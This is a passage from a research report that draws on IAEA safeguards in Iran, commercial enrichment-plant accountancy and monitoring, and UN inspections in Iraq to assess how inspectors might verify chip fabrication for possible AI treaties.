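| | IR-6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | **Total** | **108** | **101** | **82** |
| Fordow | IR-1 | none given | 6 | 6 |
| | IR-6 | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| | **Total** | **16** | **16** | **13** |

The pilot plant at Natanz had another eight full cascades installed, seven of them operating. That brings the country's total to 125 installed and 102 operating, as far as inspectors could see.

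The planned column includes only what Iran had described to the IAEA in enough detail. It leaves out a second underground hall at Natanz, which has room for 144 cascades, because Iran had given neither centrifuge types nor numbers for it. Iran had also stopped applying a rule that requires a state to submit a new plant's design as soon as it decides to build. Without that rule, a state can wait to submit the design until about 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

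The planned and installed totals at Fordow are both 16 cascades, but the machines differ. Iran intended to replace the six IR-1 cascades with cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, each of which does more than five times the work of an IR-1.

The IAEA counts a cascade as installed only when it is complete. At the main plant, Iran was filling a unit of 18 IR-4 cascades. It had finished 11, was working on another and had placed a few centrifuges in each of the other six. The installed column excludes those seven unfinished cascades, as well as up to about 370 centrifuges that the pilot plant was running singly or in smaller cascades (own arithmetic).

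A cascade counts as operating if Iran has "fed [it] with UF6 for enrichment of collected product". Requiring collected product excludes single machines under test and passivation, a preparatory step in which operators run gas through a new cascade and then mix the enriched and depleted streams back together. By the same standard, a fab that exposed wafers and then scrapped them would not count as operating.

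This definition can miss important enrichment. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in November 2021 Iran fed uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent into several advanced centrifuges at the pilot plant and recombined the streams. Because Iran collected no product, the IAEA may not know what enrichment level the machines reached. Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security think it could have been weapon grade. They offer no direct evidence, but the definition would not have ruled it out.

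### Operating and enriching

"Operating" also does not specify when a cascade last received uranium. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA explained in a footnote to its May 2024 report that operating centrifuges include those that had enriched uranium earlier. Centrifuges count as enriching if they are enriching uranium when inspectors visit.

On May 21, 2024, inspectors found 46 of the 72 installed cascades enriching uranium at the main plant at Natanz. In the previous quarter 51 had been enriching, so at least five cascades were "operating" by the IAEA's definition while producing nothing. The plant's monthly output of uranium enriched up to 5 percent fell by about 25 percent from the previous quarter, although the number of installed cascades had not changed.

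By May 2025 the distinction no longer affected the main plant's figures, because inspectors found all 82 operating cascades receiving uranium.

The reasons cascades sat idle had probably changed as well. Of the 26 idle cascades in May 2024, 16 held IR-2m machines, and Iran had installed no new IR-2m cascades since February 2023. Iran had therefore left some usable machines idle for over a year. A year later, 11 of the 19 idle cascades held IR-4s. Iran had just finished installing 11 IR-4 cascades, so the idle ones had probably not yet been fed uranium.

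At Fordow, three of the ten IR-6 cascades were further from use because Iran had not begun passivating them or reinstalled the station that feeds gas into their unit and withdraws it. The installed column therefore includes both cascades that Iran could restart quickly and cascades that were complete but not ready to run.

### Estimates of installed and enriching capacity

The IAEA counts cascades and does not convert them into SWU. The Institute for Science and International Security makes the conversion by multiplying the number of centrifuges of each model by an estimate of what one machine achieves in a full cascade. The table combines the Institute's figures for May 2024 with its figures for February 2025 from *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025). The percentages are this report's own calculations.

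| | May 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | about 14,600 | about 20,600 |
| Centrifuges enriching | 10,031 | 16,880 |
| Share of centrifuges enriching | 69% | 82% |
| Installed capacity, SWU a year | about 34,500 | 58,763 |
| Enriching capacity, SWU a year | 19,030 | 45,593 |
| Share of capacity enriching | 55% | 78% |

For February 2025, Albright and colleagues give a total of 43,768 SWU a year for the centrifuges enriching uranium, but their figures for the individual plants add up to 45,593. The total omits the new underground part of the pilot plant, though they include its 411 centrifuges in their machine count.

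In both years the share of capacity in use was lower than the share of centrifuges in use, because most of the idle centrifuges were higher-capacity models. An observer who knew only that 69 percent of the centrifuges were enriching in May 2024 would have overestimated how much of its capacity Iran was using.

Installed capacity was a better guide than operating capacity to what Iran could do within a year. By February 2025, Iran's operating capacity had grown to 2.4 times its May 2024 level and exceeded the total capacity installed in May 2024. Part of the increase came from new centrifuges and part from starting centrifuges that were already installed.

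These estimates depend on the rating assigned to each centrifuge model. The institute uses 0.9 SWU a year for the IR-1, and its totals for Fordow imply about 5.25 for the IR-6 (own arithmetic). In 2016, before Iran had run the IR-6 in production, the institute estimated 6.5. The ratings of some rarer models in the pilot plant are rough guesses.

The institute's centrifuge ratings can be checked against reported production. Between February and May 2024, the main plant produced 611 kg of uranium enriched up to 5 percent from natural uranium. If the product averaged 4.5 percent, the plant was doing about 13,100 SWU a year with waste at 0.4 percent, or about 15,400 with waste at 0.3 percent (own arithmetic). The institute estimated 13,300 SWU a year for the machines then enriching there, so its ratings are unlikely to be far off, though they may be slightly low.

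Applying the same ratings to the changes that the IAEA reported in May 2025 gives a capacity of roughly 64,000 SWU a year for Iran's installed centrifuges and 50,000 for those that were enriching (own arithmetic). The 19 idle cascades at the main plant account for about 12,000 SWU a year of the difference, more than twice the capacity of the 5,060 centrifuges that the deal had let Iran run.

Breakout estimates depend on whether the analyst counts installed or operating centrifuges. Albright and colleagues calculated in 2025 that Fordow could turn Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium into 174 kg of weapon-grade uranium in a little over three weeks. They assumed that Iran would use all ten installed IR-6 cascades, including three it had not yet prepared. With only the seven that were enriching, it would take about 32 days (own arithmetic). Either set of cascades could produce the first 25 kg,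 which Albright's institute treats as enough for one bomb, in less than a week, with a difference of a day or two between them. The idle cascades therefore had little effect on how soon Iran could make a first bomb and more on how many bombs it could make in a month.

### More output from the same two cascades

In November 2022, Iran started enriching uranium to 60 percent in two connected IR-6 cascades at Fordow, with up to 350 centrifuges in total. It fed them uranium enriched to up to 5 percent until December 5, 2024, when it switched to uranium enriched to up to 20 percent. The centrifuges and the enrichment level of the product stayed the same, but the IAEA reports that output rose to over 34 kg of uranium a month. Albright and colleagues put the earlier rate at 4.6 kg a month and the average for the first two months after the change at 31.9 kg, a nearly sevenfold increase.

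The separative work formula used for the deal's breakout times explains most of it. This report's calculation below assumes 350 centrifuges, each producing 5 separative work units (SWU) a year, with waste containing 2 percent uranium-235 for the old feed and 4 percent for the new one.

| Feed | Work per kg of 60 percent uranium | Calculated output a month | Reported output a month |
|---|---|---|---|
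| 5 percent | 17.3 SWU | 8.4 kg | 4.6 kg |
| 20 percent | 4.5 SWU | 32.6 kg | 31.9 kg |

Uranium at 20 percent has already had most of the enrichment work needed to reach 60 percent, so each kilogram of product takes about a quarter as much work from the two cascades as it would starting from 5 percent. Albright and colleagues derived the figure of 5 SWU from the production run in the last row, so the close match there is not independent confirmation. In the first row, actual output was well below the calculated figure, probably because two cascades are poorly suited to enriching from 5 to 60 percent in one step.

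Iran could not have kept up this rate for long. Between February 8 and May 16, 2025, it fed 560 kg of UF6 enriched to 20 percent into the cascades and produced only 68 kg of new material at that level. Its stock of 20 percent uranium in UF6 fell from 607 kg in February to an estimated 184 kg on June 13, less than two months' supply at that pace (own arithmetic).

The supply of 20 percent enriched uranium had replaced the two IR-6 cascades as the limit on production of 60 percent uranium. In chipmaking, the limit can similarly move from scanners to memory or packaging. On June 12, Iran told the IAEA that it intended to make 20 percent uranium in Fordow's other IR-6 unit, which had previously enriched only to 5 percent. That change would have eased the shortage, again without adding centrifuges.

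Counting centrifuges can also fail to reveal changes in pipework. In January 2023, Iran changed how the same two cascades fed each other without declaring it. Inspectors sampled the product and found particles enriched to nearly 84 percent.

### How the IAEA lost track of the centrifuges

When Iran stopped implementing the deal in February 2021, inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants under Iran's older safeguards agreement, but they could no longer get daily access on request. They lost the right to monitor stored centrifuges, the production of rotor tubes and bellows, and the supply of uranium ore concentrate. They also could no longer visit undeclared sites under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA broader access.

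Some IAEA equipment kept recording at first, although Iran withheld the data. If Iran had later handed over complete recordings, inspectors might have filled the gap by reconstructing what its workshops had produced. In June 2022, all the monitoring equipment installed for the deal was removed at Iran's demand, and nothing was recorded after that. The IAEA concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors and bellows and could not restore it.

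The IAEA's September 2025 report lists the dates of the agency's last checks, which show how uneven its knowledge had become by the time of the attacks.

| Subject | Last check |
|---|---|
| Cascades at the Natanz pilot plant | June 11, 2025 |
| Cascades at Fordow | June 10, 2025 |
| Cascades at the main Natanz plant | May 27, 2025 |
| Enrichment monitors on the pipes | June 2022 |
| Manufacture of centrifuges | February 2021 |
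| Production of centrifuge components | February 2021 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 |

The number of centrifuges outside the declared plants can be written as:

**E = B + M − L − D**

The number of centrifuges Iran has outside its declared plants equals the total it had in February 2021, plus those it has made since, minus those that have broken or been scrapped and those now in the declared plants. Under the nuclear deal, inspectors tracked every rotor, so they could estimate each of these quantities. After 2021 they still knew how many centrifuges were in the declared plants, but not how many Iran had made or lost. Their count at Natanz and Fordow, which had previously helped to establish a maximum for the national total, therefore became a minimum.

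Iran made its own centrifuges, so no foreign supplier's sales records could stand in for M, as ASML's could for EUV scanners.

Iran's installations show how little outsiders knew about M. Iran installed about 2,600 IR-2m centrifuges between September 2022 and February 2023, and Albright and colleagues could not tell whether they were new or came from secret storage. They suggest that Iran may have built many of them before 2016 and falsely declared that it had not. This is speculation, but no one can refute it without the missing records.

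Between May 2024 and February 2025, Iran installed nearly 6,000 advanced centrifuges. If it had set aside one for every 20 it installed, it would have about 300 (own arithmetic), enough for a hidden cascade of 174 with plenty of spares.

The harm one such cascade could do depends on the uranium available to it. At 5 SWU a year per machine, 174 IR-6s would need about six years to make one bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium, but about five weeks and 43 kg of feed if they started from 60 percent material (own arithmetic). By June 2025 Iran had more than ten times that much 60 percent material. As its stock of highly enriched uranium grew, an error of less than 1 percent in the centrifuge count became large enough to matter.

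Iran would also have needed to move the uranium out of a monitored store. The IAEA had stronger evidence on the uranium than on the centrifuges, because its inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Albright and colleagues worried in 2024 about this combination of known uranium and unknown centrifuges. They thought three or four secret cascades could quickly enrich the stock to weapon grade.

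### After the strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections on June 13 and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month. On July 2, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

From then on the IAEA depended on commercial satellite images. These indicated that the attacks had directly hit the underground halls at Natanz and destroyed the pilot plant's above-ground building. The agency expected very significant damage at Fordow. The attacks also hit buildings in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan where Iran had made centrifuges or their parts.

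Satellite images of a damaged roof or tunnel entrance do not show how many centrifuges still work beneath it. In November 2025 the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reported that some centrifuges had probably survived. The strikes on the plants could reduce D in the equation above, but inspectors learned nothing about E from them. Any hidden stock would then have made up a larger share of Iran's remaining capacity.

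Even the list of declared plants became uncertain. On June 12, the day before the first attack, Iran announced a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but had to cancel. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is, whether it contains uranium or whether it has ever run.

Inspections partly resumed that autumn. In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return, and inspectors visited several undamaged sites. On November 20 the IAEA's Board of Governors asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuge inventories, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

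In its report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, dated February 27, 2026, the IAEA said it could not provide any information on how many centrifuges Iran had or whether Iran was still making them. Iran had let inspectors into nearly all the undamaged facilities but none of the four enrichment plants. Satellite images showed activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency could not confirm the purpose of that activity.

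The United States and Israel attacked again the next day. By June 4, the date of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), inspectors had returned only to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. The agency could not verify the centrifuge inventory, the size of the uranium stock or whether enrichment had stopped. It said it could not report on the uranium because it had no access to the enrichment plants, but it attributed the gap in its knowledge of centrifuges to its exclusion from the workshops since February 2021.

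The situation had hardly changed by November 2026. *Iran*, a 2026 Libnanews article, cites a confidential IAEA report as saying that the agency still did not know where the Isfahan plant was. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the same report states that the agency did not know the whereabouts of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. These figures are estimates for June 13, 2025, not for Iran's current stockpile. The IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of the uranium, but this is not evidence that it did.

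Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has proposed that inspectors return gradually. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* mentions that they visited Bushehr in September. After the November board meeting opened, Grossi confirmed that they had been nowhere else, according to Perfil's *Rafael Grossi advirtió que el OIEA lleva más de un año*. Iran has ruled out regular monitoring under present conditions.

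In Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, blames the attacks for the loss of continuity of knowledge. He has a point about the uranium, since inspectors had verified nearly all of the most highly enriched material until the bombing began, though Iran has prolonged the gap by refusing to readmit them. But the attacks don't explain the gap in centrifuge records, because Iran itself ended monitoring of centrifuge production more than four years before the first strike. If inspectors returned to every declared plant, they could count the machines still there, but they would have no record of how many Iran had made since February 2021.

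## Commercial enrichment plants, where inspectors measure output

Urenco, a European company, has plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands, Gronau in Germany and Eunice in New Mexico, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. No agreement limits how many centrifuges the company can have. At large commercial plants, the IAEA mainly checks the uranium that goes in and comes out.

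A limit like the one at Natanz would not work for a large commercial plant, because keeping the plant a year away from a bomb would mean removing nearly all its centrifuges. *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009) gives 3,000 tonnes SWU a year, or 3 million SWU, as typical of large new plants. That is about 600 times the capacity of the 5,060 centrifuges Iran could run under the nuclear deal. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014) uses a rule of thumb of 5,000 SWU to turn natural uranium into enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. The commercial plant does that much separative work in about 15 hours (own arithmetic), although its cascades are not arranged to make weapon-grade uranium.

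### Three ways to cheat

The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide, names three kinds of cheating that inspectors have to detect in time.

| What the operator does | Would a machine count reveal it? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Diverts declared uranium | No | A shortfall in the uranium balance |
| Enriches undeclared feed to the normal level | Only indirectly, by showing that the plant has capacity to spare | Undeclared cylinders, or unexplained flows into and out of the cascades |
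| Enriches uranium beyond the declared level | No, unless the operator adds machines to do it | Changed pipework, swipe samples, enrichment monitors |

An operator may not have to change the pipes to enrich uranium beyond the declared level. Weber and Smith (2019), in *Simulation of Undeclared Operations at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, modeled several kinds of undeclared operation, such as feeding enriched uranium back into a cascade, that leave every connection between the centrifuges as designed. An inspector who only counted the centrifuges and traced the pipes would not detect these operations.

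*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) gives the IAEA's detection goals. Inspectors should detect the diversion of 75 kg of uranium-235 in natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium within a year, and of 25 kg in highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more) within a month. The goal is looser for low-enriched uranium because a state would have to enrich it further before using it in a weapon, even though most of the separative work is already done.

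### A small uranium balance

The IAEA's basic method is material accountancy, which compares the uranium entering a defined area with the uranium leaving it. The balance is:

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Inspectors calculate the material balance once for all uranium and once for uranium-235 alone. Suppose a plant feeds 10,000 kg of natural uranium into its cascades and has the same stock at the start and end of the period. The enrichment levels in this example are those of the model plants in *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010). The quantities are this report's calculations.

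| | Uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed in | 10,000 kg | 0.711% | 71.1 kg |
| Product out | 796 kg | 5% | 39.8 kg |
| Tails (depleted uranium) out | 9,204 kg | 0.34% | 31.3 kg |
| Unaccounted for | 0 kg | | 0 kg |

Once inspectors know the amount of feed and the three enrichment levels, they can use the two balances to calculate the amounts of product and tails. The operator could get more product from the same feed only by leaving less uranium-235 in the tails, and inspectors can measure how much is left. Even if the tails contained none, the plant could make no more than 1,422 kg of 5 percent uranium from this feed, however many centrifuges it had.

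If the operator secretly removes 100 kg of product, the uranium balance will be 100 kg short and the uranium-235 balance 5 kg short. Replacing the missing product with 100 kg of tails would restore the total weight but leave the uranium-235 balance 4.7 kg short. Making 10 kg of highly enriched uranium at 90 percent from the declared feed would also leave a gap, because the declared product and tails would contain 9 kg less uranium-235.

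Suppose the operator brings in another 2,000 kg of natural uranium without declaring it. The plant turns it into 159 kg of product and 1,841 kg of tails, and the operator secretly removes both. The plant has processed 12,000 kg, but the records show 10,000 kg in and 10,000 kg out, and every cylinder that inspectors measure matches its record. The material balance shows no missing uranium, because the undeclared material removed equals the undeclared material brought in.

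The spare capacity needed for this scheme can reveal it. The declared flows require about 5,350 SWU, and the secret feed requires another 1,070. If the plant could have done 6,500 SWU in that period, about 1,150 SWU are unexplained. According to the IAEA guide, inspectors compare declared flows with design capacity in this way at some plants. The comparison requires an estimate of what the installed centrifuges can do, which depends on their number and type. An unexplained gap doesn't prove cheating, since some machines may have stood idle.

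### How accurately inspectors can measure uranium

Inspectors do most of their measuring in the cylinder storage yard. They choose cylinders at random and weigh them either on their own portable load cells or on the operator's scale, which they test with reference weights kept under IAEA seal. A full feed cylinder weighs about 14 tonnes and a full product cylinder about 2.5 tonnes.

Durst and colleagues report that the operator's scales are normally accurate to about 0.01 percent of the total weight, and the IAEA's load cells to within 1 to 5 percent. Boyer says inspectors can weigh a cylinder to within 1 to 5 kg, which is more plausible. An error of 5 percent on a feed cylinder would be 700 kg, while the weighing target in the 2010 Los Alamos study is 0.05 percent, or about 7 kg. Durst and colleagues may have written percent where they meant kilograms.

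Inspectors then measure enrichment by holding a gamma-ray detector against the cylinder, after checking the thickness of the steel with ultrasound. Boyer gives an uncertainty of 5 to 25 percent for this measurement. Laboratory analysis of a uranium sample reduces the uncertainty to between 0.1 and 0.5 percent, but shipping and analyzing the sample can take months. Inspectors can use the detector to find a cylinder that is empty or filled with the wrong material, and laboratory analysis to detect an operator who takes a little from many cylinders.

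Checking every cylinder so carefully would take too much work. The IAEA aims to have all of the flow available for verification and to verify at least 20 percent of it. Boyer and colleagues calculated in 2010 that a plant with a capacity of 3,000 tonnes SWU a year handles 1,644 cylinders annually. For a 50 percent chance of detecting a diversion, inspectors would have to check 429 of them, including 119 by laboratory analysis. In a country where the Additional Protocol is in force, they could accept a 20 percent chance and check only 153.

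Even good measurements leave some error in a plant's uranium accounts. The IAEA expects an enrichment plant's annual balance to have a standard deviation (a typical error) of 0.2 percent, the smallest for any kind of plant that handles uranium in bulk. To avoid false accusations, it sets its diversion alarm at three standard deviations, and a diversion of that size has a 50 percent chance of triggering the alarm. The standard deviations below come from the 2010 study, and this report calculated the alarm levels from them.

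| Plant capacity, tonnes SWU a year | Uranium-235 in a year's feed | Standard deviation of the balance | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6,566 kg | 13 kg | 39 kg |
| 3,000 | 39,396 kg | 79 kg | 237 kg |
| 9,000 | 118,187 kg | 236 kg | 708 kg |

At the smallest plant, the alarm level is well below the IAEA's goal of 75 kg. At the largest, an operator could divert nine times that amount and still have an even chance of not triggering the alarm. The measurement error grows with the amount of uranium processed, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same, so material accountancy alone is inadequate for the largest plants.

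### Unannounced visits to the cascade halls

For many years, plant operators were reluctant to let inspectors see the centrifuges. The Hexapartite Safeguards Project, in which countries with centrifuge technology worked out a common approach to inspections, recommended a compromise in 1983. Inspectors would check uranium flows on routine visits and also have "limited frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls.

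According to Boyer, inspectors at plants below 1,000 tonnes SWU a year may ask to enter at random, 4 to 12 times a year, and the operator must let them in within two hours. Inspectors can check the plant without counting the centrifuges. They compare the pipes with the declared layout and look for new valves or places where someone could feed or withdraw UF6. They can also measure the enrichment of gas in the pipes and, at some plants, take samples.

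An operator could not rebuild a cascade in two hours, but could finish cheating between visits. Boyer and colleagues concluded in 2010 that unannounced inspections can detect the production of highly enriched uranium only if the plant needs about 20 to 30 days to make enough for a bomb. They expected only small plants to be that slow. Goldston, Walker and Glaser of Princeton University calculated that if the operator of a plant with a capacity of 4,000 tonnes SWU a year reconfigured one unit of 500, the operator could make enough weapon-usable uranium for 17 bombs a month, or about one every two days. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that the unit can use ten days' worth of earlier production of uranium enriched to 5 percent, as well as the continuing output of the rest of the plant. Even so, monthly inspections could come far too late.

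Swipe samples make it harder to hide what happened between visits. Since 1996, inspectors have wiped surfaces in cascade halls and sent the cloths to laboratories that look for traces of uranium enriched above the declared level. An operator who made highly enriched uranium and then restored the original piping would also have to remove those traces. But the results take time, and contamination from a site's earlier work can make them hard to interpret. Swipes also would not help detect undeclared feed, because uranium secretly enriched to 5 percent looks the same as uranium declared at that level.

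The Hexapartite approach did not address undeclared feed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5" Sch40 SS Pipe* refers to an IAEA model approach, dated June 2006, that made undeclared feed one of its three main concerns. The new approach combined random inspections with a "mailbox", an electronic record whose entries the operator cannot change. The operator records each cylinder soon after filling or disconnecting it, then keeps the cylinder in a set place for a set time. If inspectors arrive without warning and find a cylinder that is not in the mailbox, the operator can't add it to the records afterward.

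Boyer and colleagues report that a trial at Urenco's Gronau plant showed the mailbox was feasible. But it still depends on inspectors arriving while an undeclared cylinder is on site, or finding other signs of it.

### Monitors on the pipes

Continuous monitoring avoids the gaps between visits. The IAEA's online enrichment monitor, which entered service in 2016, sits on a header pipe that collects gas from many centrifuges. *Modeling and Analysis Methods for an On-line Enrichment Monitor* (2016) describes how a detector counts the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits, while sensors measure the gas's pressure and temperature, from which the instrument calculates its density. If the density stays the same and the gamma count doubles, the share of uranium-235 has doubled. The instrument can therefore track enrichment hour by hour without any information about the centrifuges.

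The IAEA first used this monitor at Natanz, where Iran had the deal's monitoring equipment removed in 2022. *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor* (Nuclear News, January 2026) described a possible successor from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Uranium deposits on the inside of a pipe also emit gamma rays, which can distort the reading. The new instrument measures the gas and the deposits separately, and it weighs less than 30 pounds, about half as much as the old one. It was due for testing at an IAEA center in Britain, so it had not yet been proven in a working plant.

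The older monitor measures enrichment, although Nuclear News says it measures the amount of uranium flowing through the pipe. If an operator enriched undeclared feed to the normal level, the reading would not change, so inspectors also need to know how much gas is flowing to detect it.

Measuring the flow directly is difficult because the gas is at very low pressure. Boyer and colleagues wrote in 2010 that an unobtrusive flow meter had been "an elusive technical goal for years", and proposed continuously recording the weight of the cylinders at the stations where uranium enters and leaves the cascades. A feed cylinder that became lighter without a matching entry in the records would show that the operator was feeding undeclared uranium. Combined with enrichment monitors, this system could also reduce the number of laboratory samples from 119 to 20 at a plant with a capacity of 3,000 tonnes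 SWU a year.

This method fails if the operator connects a cylinder somewhere that has no scale, so inspectors would still have to walk the halls and check the pipes. False alarms are another problem. *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (2017) argues for continuous monitors but warns that their false-alarm rates would have to be very low. If a plant had 50 monitors and each gave one false alarm every 100 days, inspectors would have to investigate a false alarm every two days (own arithmetic) and might soon stop treating alarms as urgent.

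### How commercial secrets shaped access

Operators want to protect their centrifuge designs from competitors. Governments also have a security reason to keep the designs secret, since a leaked design can end up in another state's program, as happened with Iran's IR-1. A protocol published by the UK government (2024) restates the IAEA's duty to take "every precaution" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets.

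Operators and the IAEA have therefore arranged inspections to show inspectors the pipes but as little as possible of the machines. The IAEA guide recommends fixed routes through the cascade halls, with sensitive equipment out of sight. Operators may cover equipment with curtains only when restricting access to the area would not protect it well enough. Durst and colleagues add that operators or national authorities typically do not allow IAEA video cameras in the halls. Inspectors usually leave sensitive drawings and photographs at the plant, in a container sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities.

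Continuous monitoring creates a new problem because detailed flow data could reveal how well the centrifuges perform. Boyer and colleagues discuss a system that would send the IAEA a daily colored signal instead of the data. Green would mean everything was working, yellow a partial failure, orange a loss of data on one or two of the three uranium streams, and red too little data to verify any of them. They acknowledge that inspectors would then lack the data to confirm that the monitors had worked properly. Sending the full data less often, or letting inspectors review it at the plant, would reduce that problem, but inspectors would learn of some violations later.

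These arrangements offer some encouragement for inspecting fabs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* argues that states accepted similar risks to their secrets in nuclear agreements. A fab might likewise let inspectors watch its loading docks without revealing its production recipes. But secrets are easier to protect at an enrichment plant, because inspectors can measure the enrichment of uranium without learning how a centrifuge works, whereas what they need to know about a chip may itself be secret.

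### Wafers in, wafers and dies out

A fab could keep a similar balance for silicon wafers:

**Wafers unaccounted for = wafers in process at the start + blank wafers received − finished wafers shipped − scrapped wafers − wafers in process at the end**

Suppose a fab starts the month with 30,000 part-finished wafers and receives 12,000 blanks. It ships 10,500 finished wafers, scraps 500 and ends the month with 31,000 in process, so the balance is zero. If inspectors found only 30,800 wafers in process, 200 would be missing, which could hold 12,800 accelerator dies at 64 large dies per wafer.

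In one respect, the wafer balance would be more precise than the uranium balance, because inspectors can count wafers exactly. The IAEA makes a similar distinction between plants that handle uranium in loose form, such as gas, and plants where it stays in separate items, such as fuel assemblies. When inspectors count items, a discrepancy points to a wrong record or a missing item. The error in a wafer count would therefore not automatically grow with the size of the fab. Fabs clean and reuse some test wafers, which would complicate the count, but inspectors could list test wafers separately.

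Scrap would be harder to verify. In an enrichment plant, inspectors can measure how much uranium-235 remains in the tails, but a defective die can look exactly like a working one until someone tests it. If the fab's 10,500 wafers each held 64 accelerator dies, they would contain 672,000 dies. If the operator declared that 45 percent worked when 60 percent did, it could hide 100,800 working dies among the rejects, enough for 50,400 two-die accelerators, and the wafer balance would still be zero. Inspectors would have to test a sample of the rejects or watch the fab destroy them.

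A fab could cheat with undeclared feed just as an enrichment plant could. If it secretly brought in 2,500 blank wafers and secretly shipped 2,500 finished ones, the declared figures would still balance. Blank wafers would be harder to trace than uranium, which is relatively rare and gives off radiation. Inspectors could compare the fab's receipts with wafer makers' sales records, as the IAEA compares the sender's and receiver's reports on a uranium cylinder. This would not expose the cheating if the wafer maker was helping the fab.

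Inspectors could use the scanners' pass counters for a check like the SWU comparison. If the fab starts 12,000 wafers a month and each needs 20 EUV passes, its scanners should make about 240,000 passes a month in steady production. If the counters showed 290,000, the extra 50,000 would be enough for 2,500 undeclared wafers. The extra passes might have an innocent explanation, since engineers run experiments and sometimes repeat a faulty exposure. Inspectors would also need to know that the list of scanners was complete and that nobody had altered the counters, so a tool inventory would support the wafer balance but could not replace it.

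With these checks, inspectors could establish how many wafers a fab had processed, but not what the chips were for. A fab could ship 10,500 wafers of phone chips one month and 10,500 wafers of accelerators the next, and the balance would be zero in both months. The enrichment monitor solves this problem for uranium because it can measure, through a pipe, the property that matters for a weapon, which is the share of uranium-235. No similar measurement works for wafers, because phone chips and accelerators contain nearly the same materials. Measuring the dies would distinguish a 100 mm² phone chip from an 800 mm² accelerator, but some data-center CPUs and networking chips are also large, and designers can divide an accelerator into several smaller dies.

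## Dual-use machine tools under inspection in Iraq, 1991–1998

The machine tools that shape centrifuge parts are a closer match for lithography scanners than centrifuges are, because they have many uses, while a uranium centrifuge is useful for little except separating isotopes. In a flow-forming machine, for example, rollers press a thick metal tube against a spinning mandrel until the tube's wall is thin and even. The finished tube may go into a civilian product, a rocket or a centrifuge. In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors in Iraq tried to verify both where such machines were and what they made.

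The inspectors' authority came from the ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War. According to a 2003 statement by the chief inspector Hans Blix, reproduced on the website Al-Bab, Security Council resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its banned weapons programs, let inspectors verify the declarations and give up the banned items under supervision. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled missiles and chemical and biological weapons, while the IAEA handled the nuclear program through a special Action Team. Iraq could keep missiles with a range of up to 150 km, so it also kept missile factories and their machine tools.

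In October 1991, resolution 715 approved long-term monitoring plans from UNSCOM and the IAEA. Iraq refused to accept it until November 1993, and UNSCOM's missile monitoring began only in August 1994. The full system therefore ran for little more than four years.

### How the system worked

The plans listed "dual-purpose" items. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1994) defines these as items that have permitted uses but could also help a state acquire banned weapons. Iraq had to declare these items, and what it did with them, every six months.

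Whether the nuclear list covered a machine could depend on fine technical details. *Nuclear*, by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, compares the list with a balancing machine that an Iraqi engineering center had ordered. Balancing machines check whether a spinning part is evenly weighted. One entry covered only machines faster than 5,000 revolutions per minute, and this one reached 3,000. Another set no minimum speed, and on the Survey Group's figures the machine seems to have met all its conditions. Iraq never received the machine. An Iraqi factory that repaired jet engines did buy a balancing machine, with a top speed of 4,000 revolutions per minute, and Iraq declared it as not covered by the list.

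After Iraq made its declarations, inspectors carried out baseline inspections to decide which sites needed monitoring. One team visited more than 30 missile-related facilities between March and May 1994. For each, it wrote a protocol that described the site and set out the machines to tag, the places where a camera would help and the plan for later visits.

Inspectors then fixed tamper-proof tags to the machines. At biological sites, they also photographed each item and entered its description in a database. Iraq had to give 30 days' notice before moving or modifying a tagged item at these sites, and could go ahead if UNSCOM did not object.

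UNSCOM put cameras only where the footage would be informative. In missile factories, they monitored propellant mixers, equipment for making liquid-fuel engines, assembly lines and engine test stands. The cameras sent footage to a monitoring center in Baghdad. Inspectors based there also made unannounced visits to sites, including ones Iraq had not declared, to check that the list of sites was complete.

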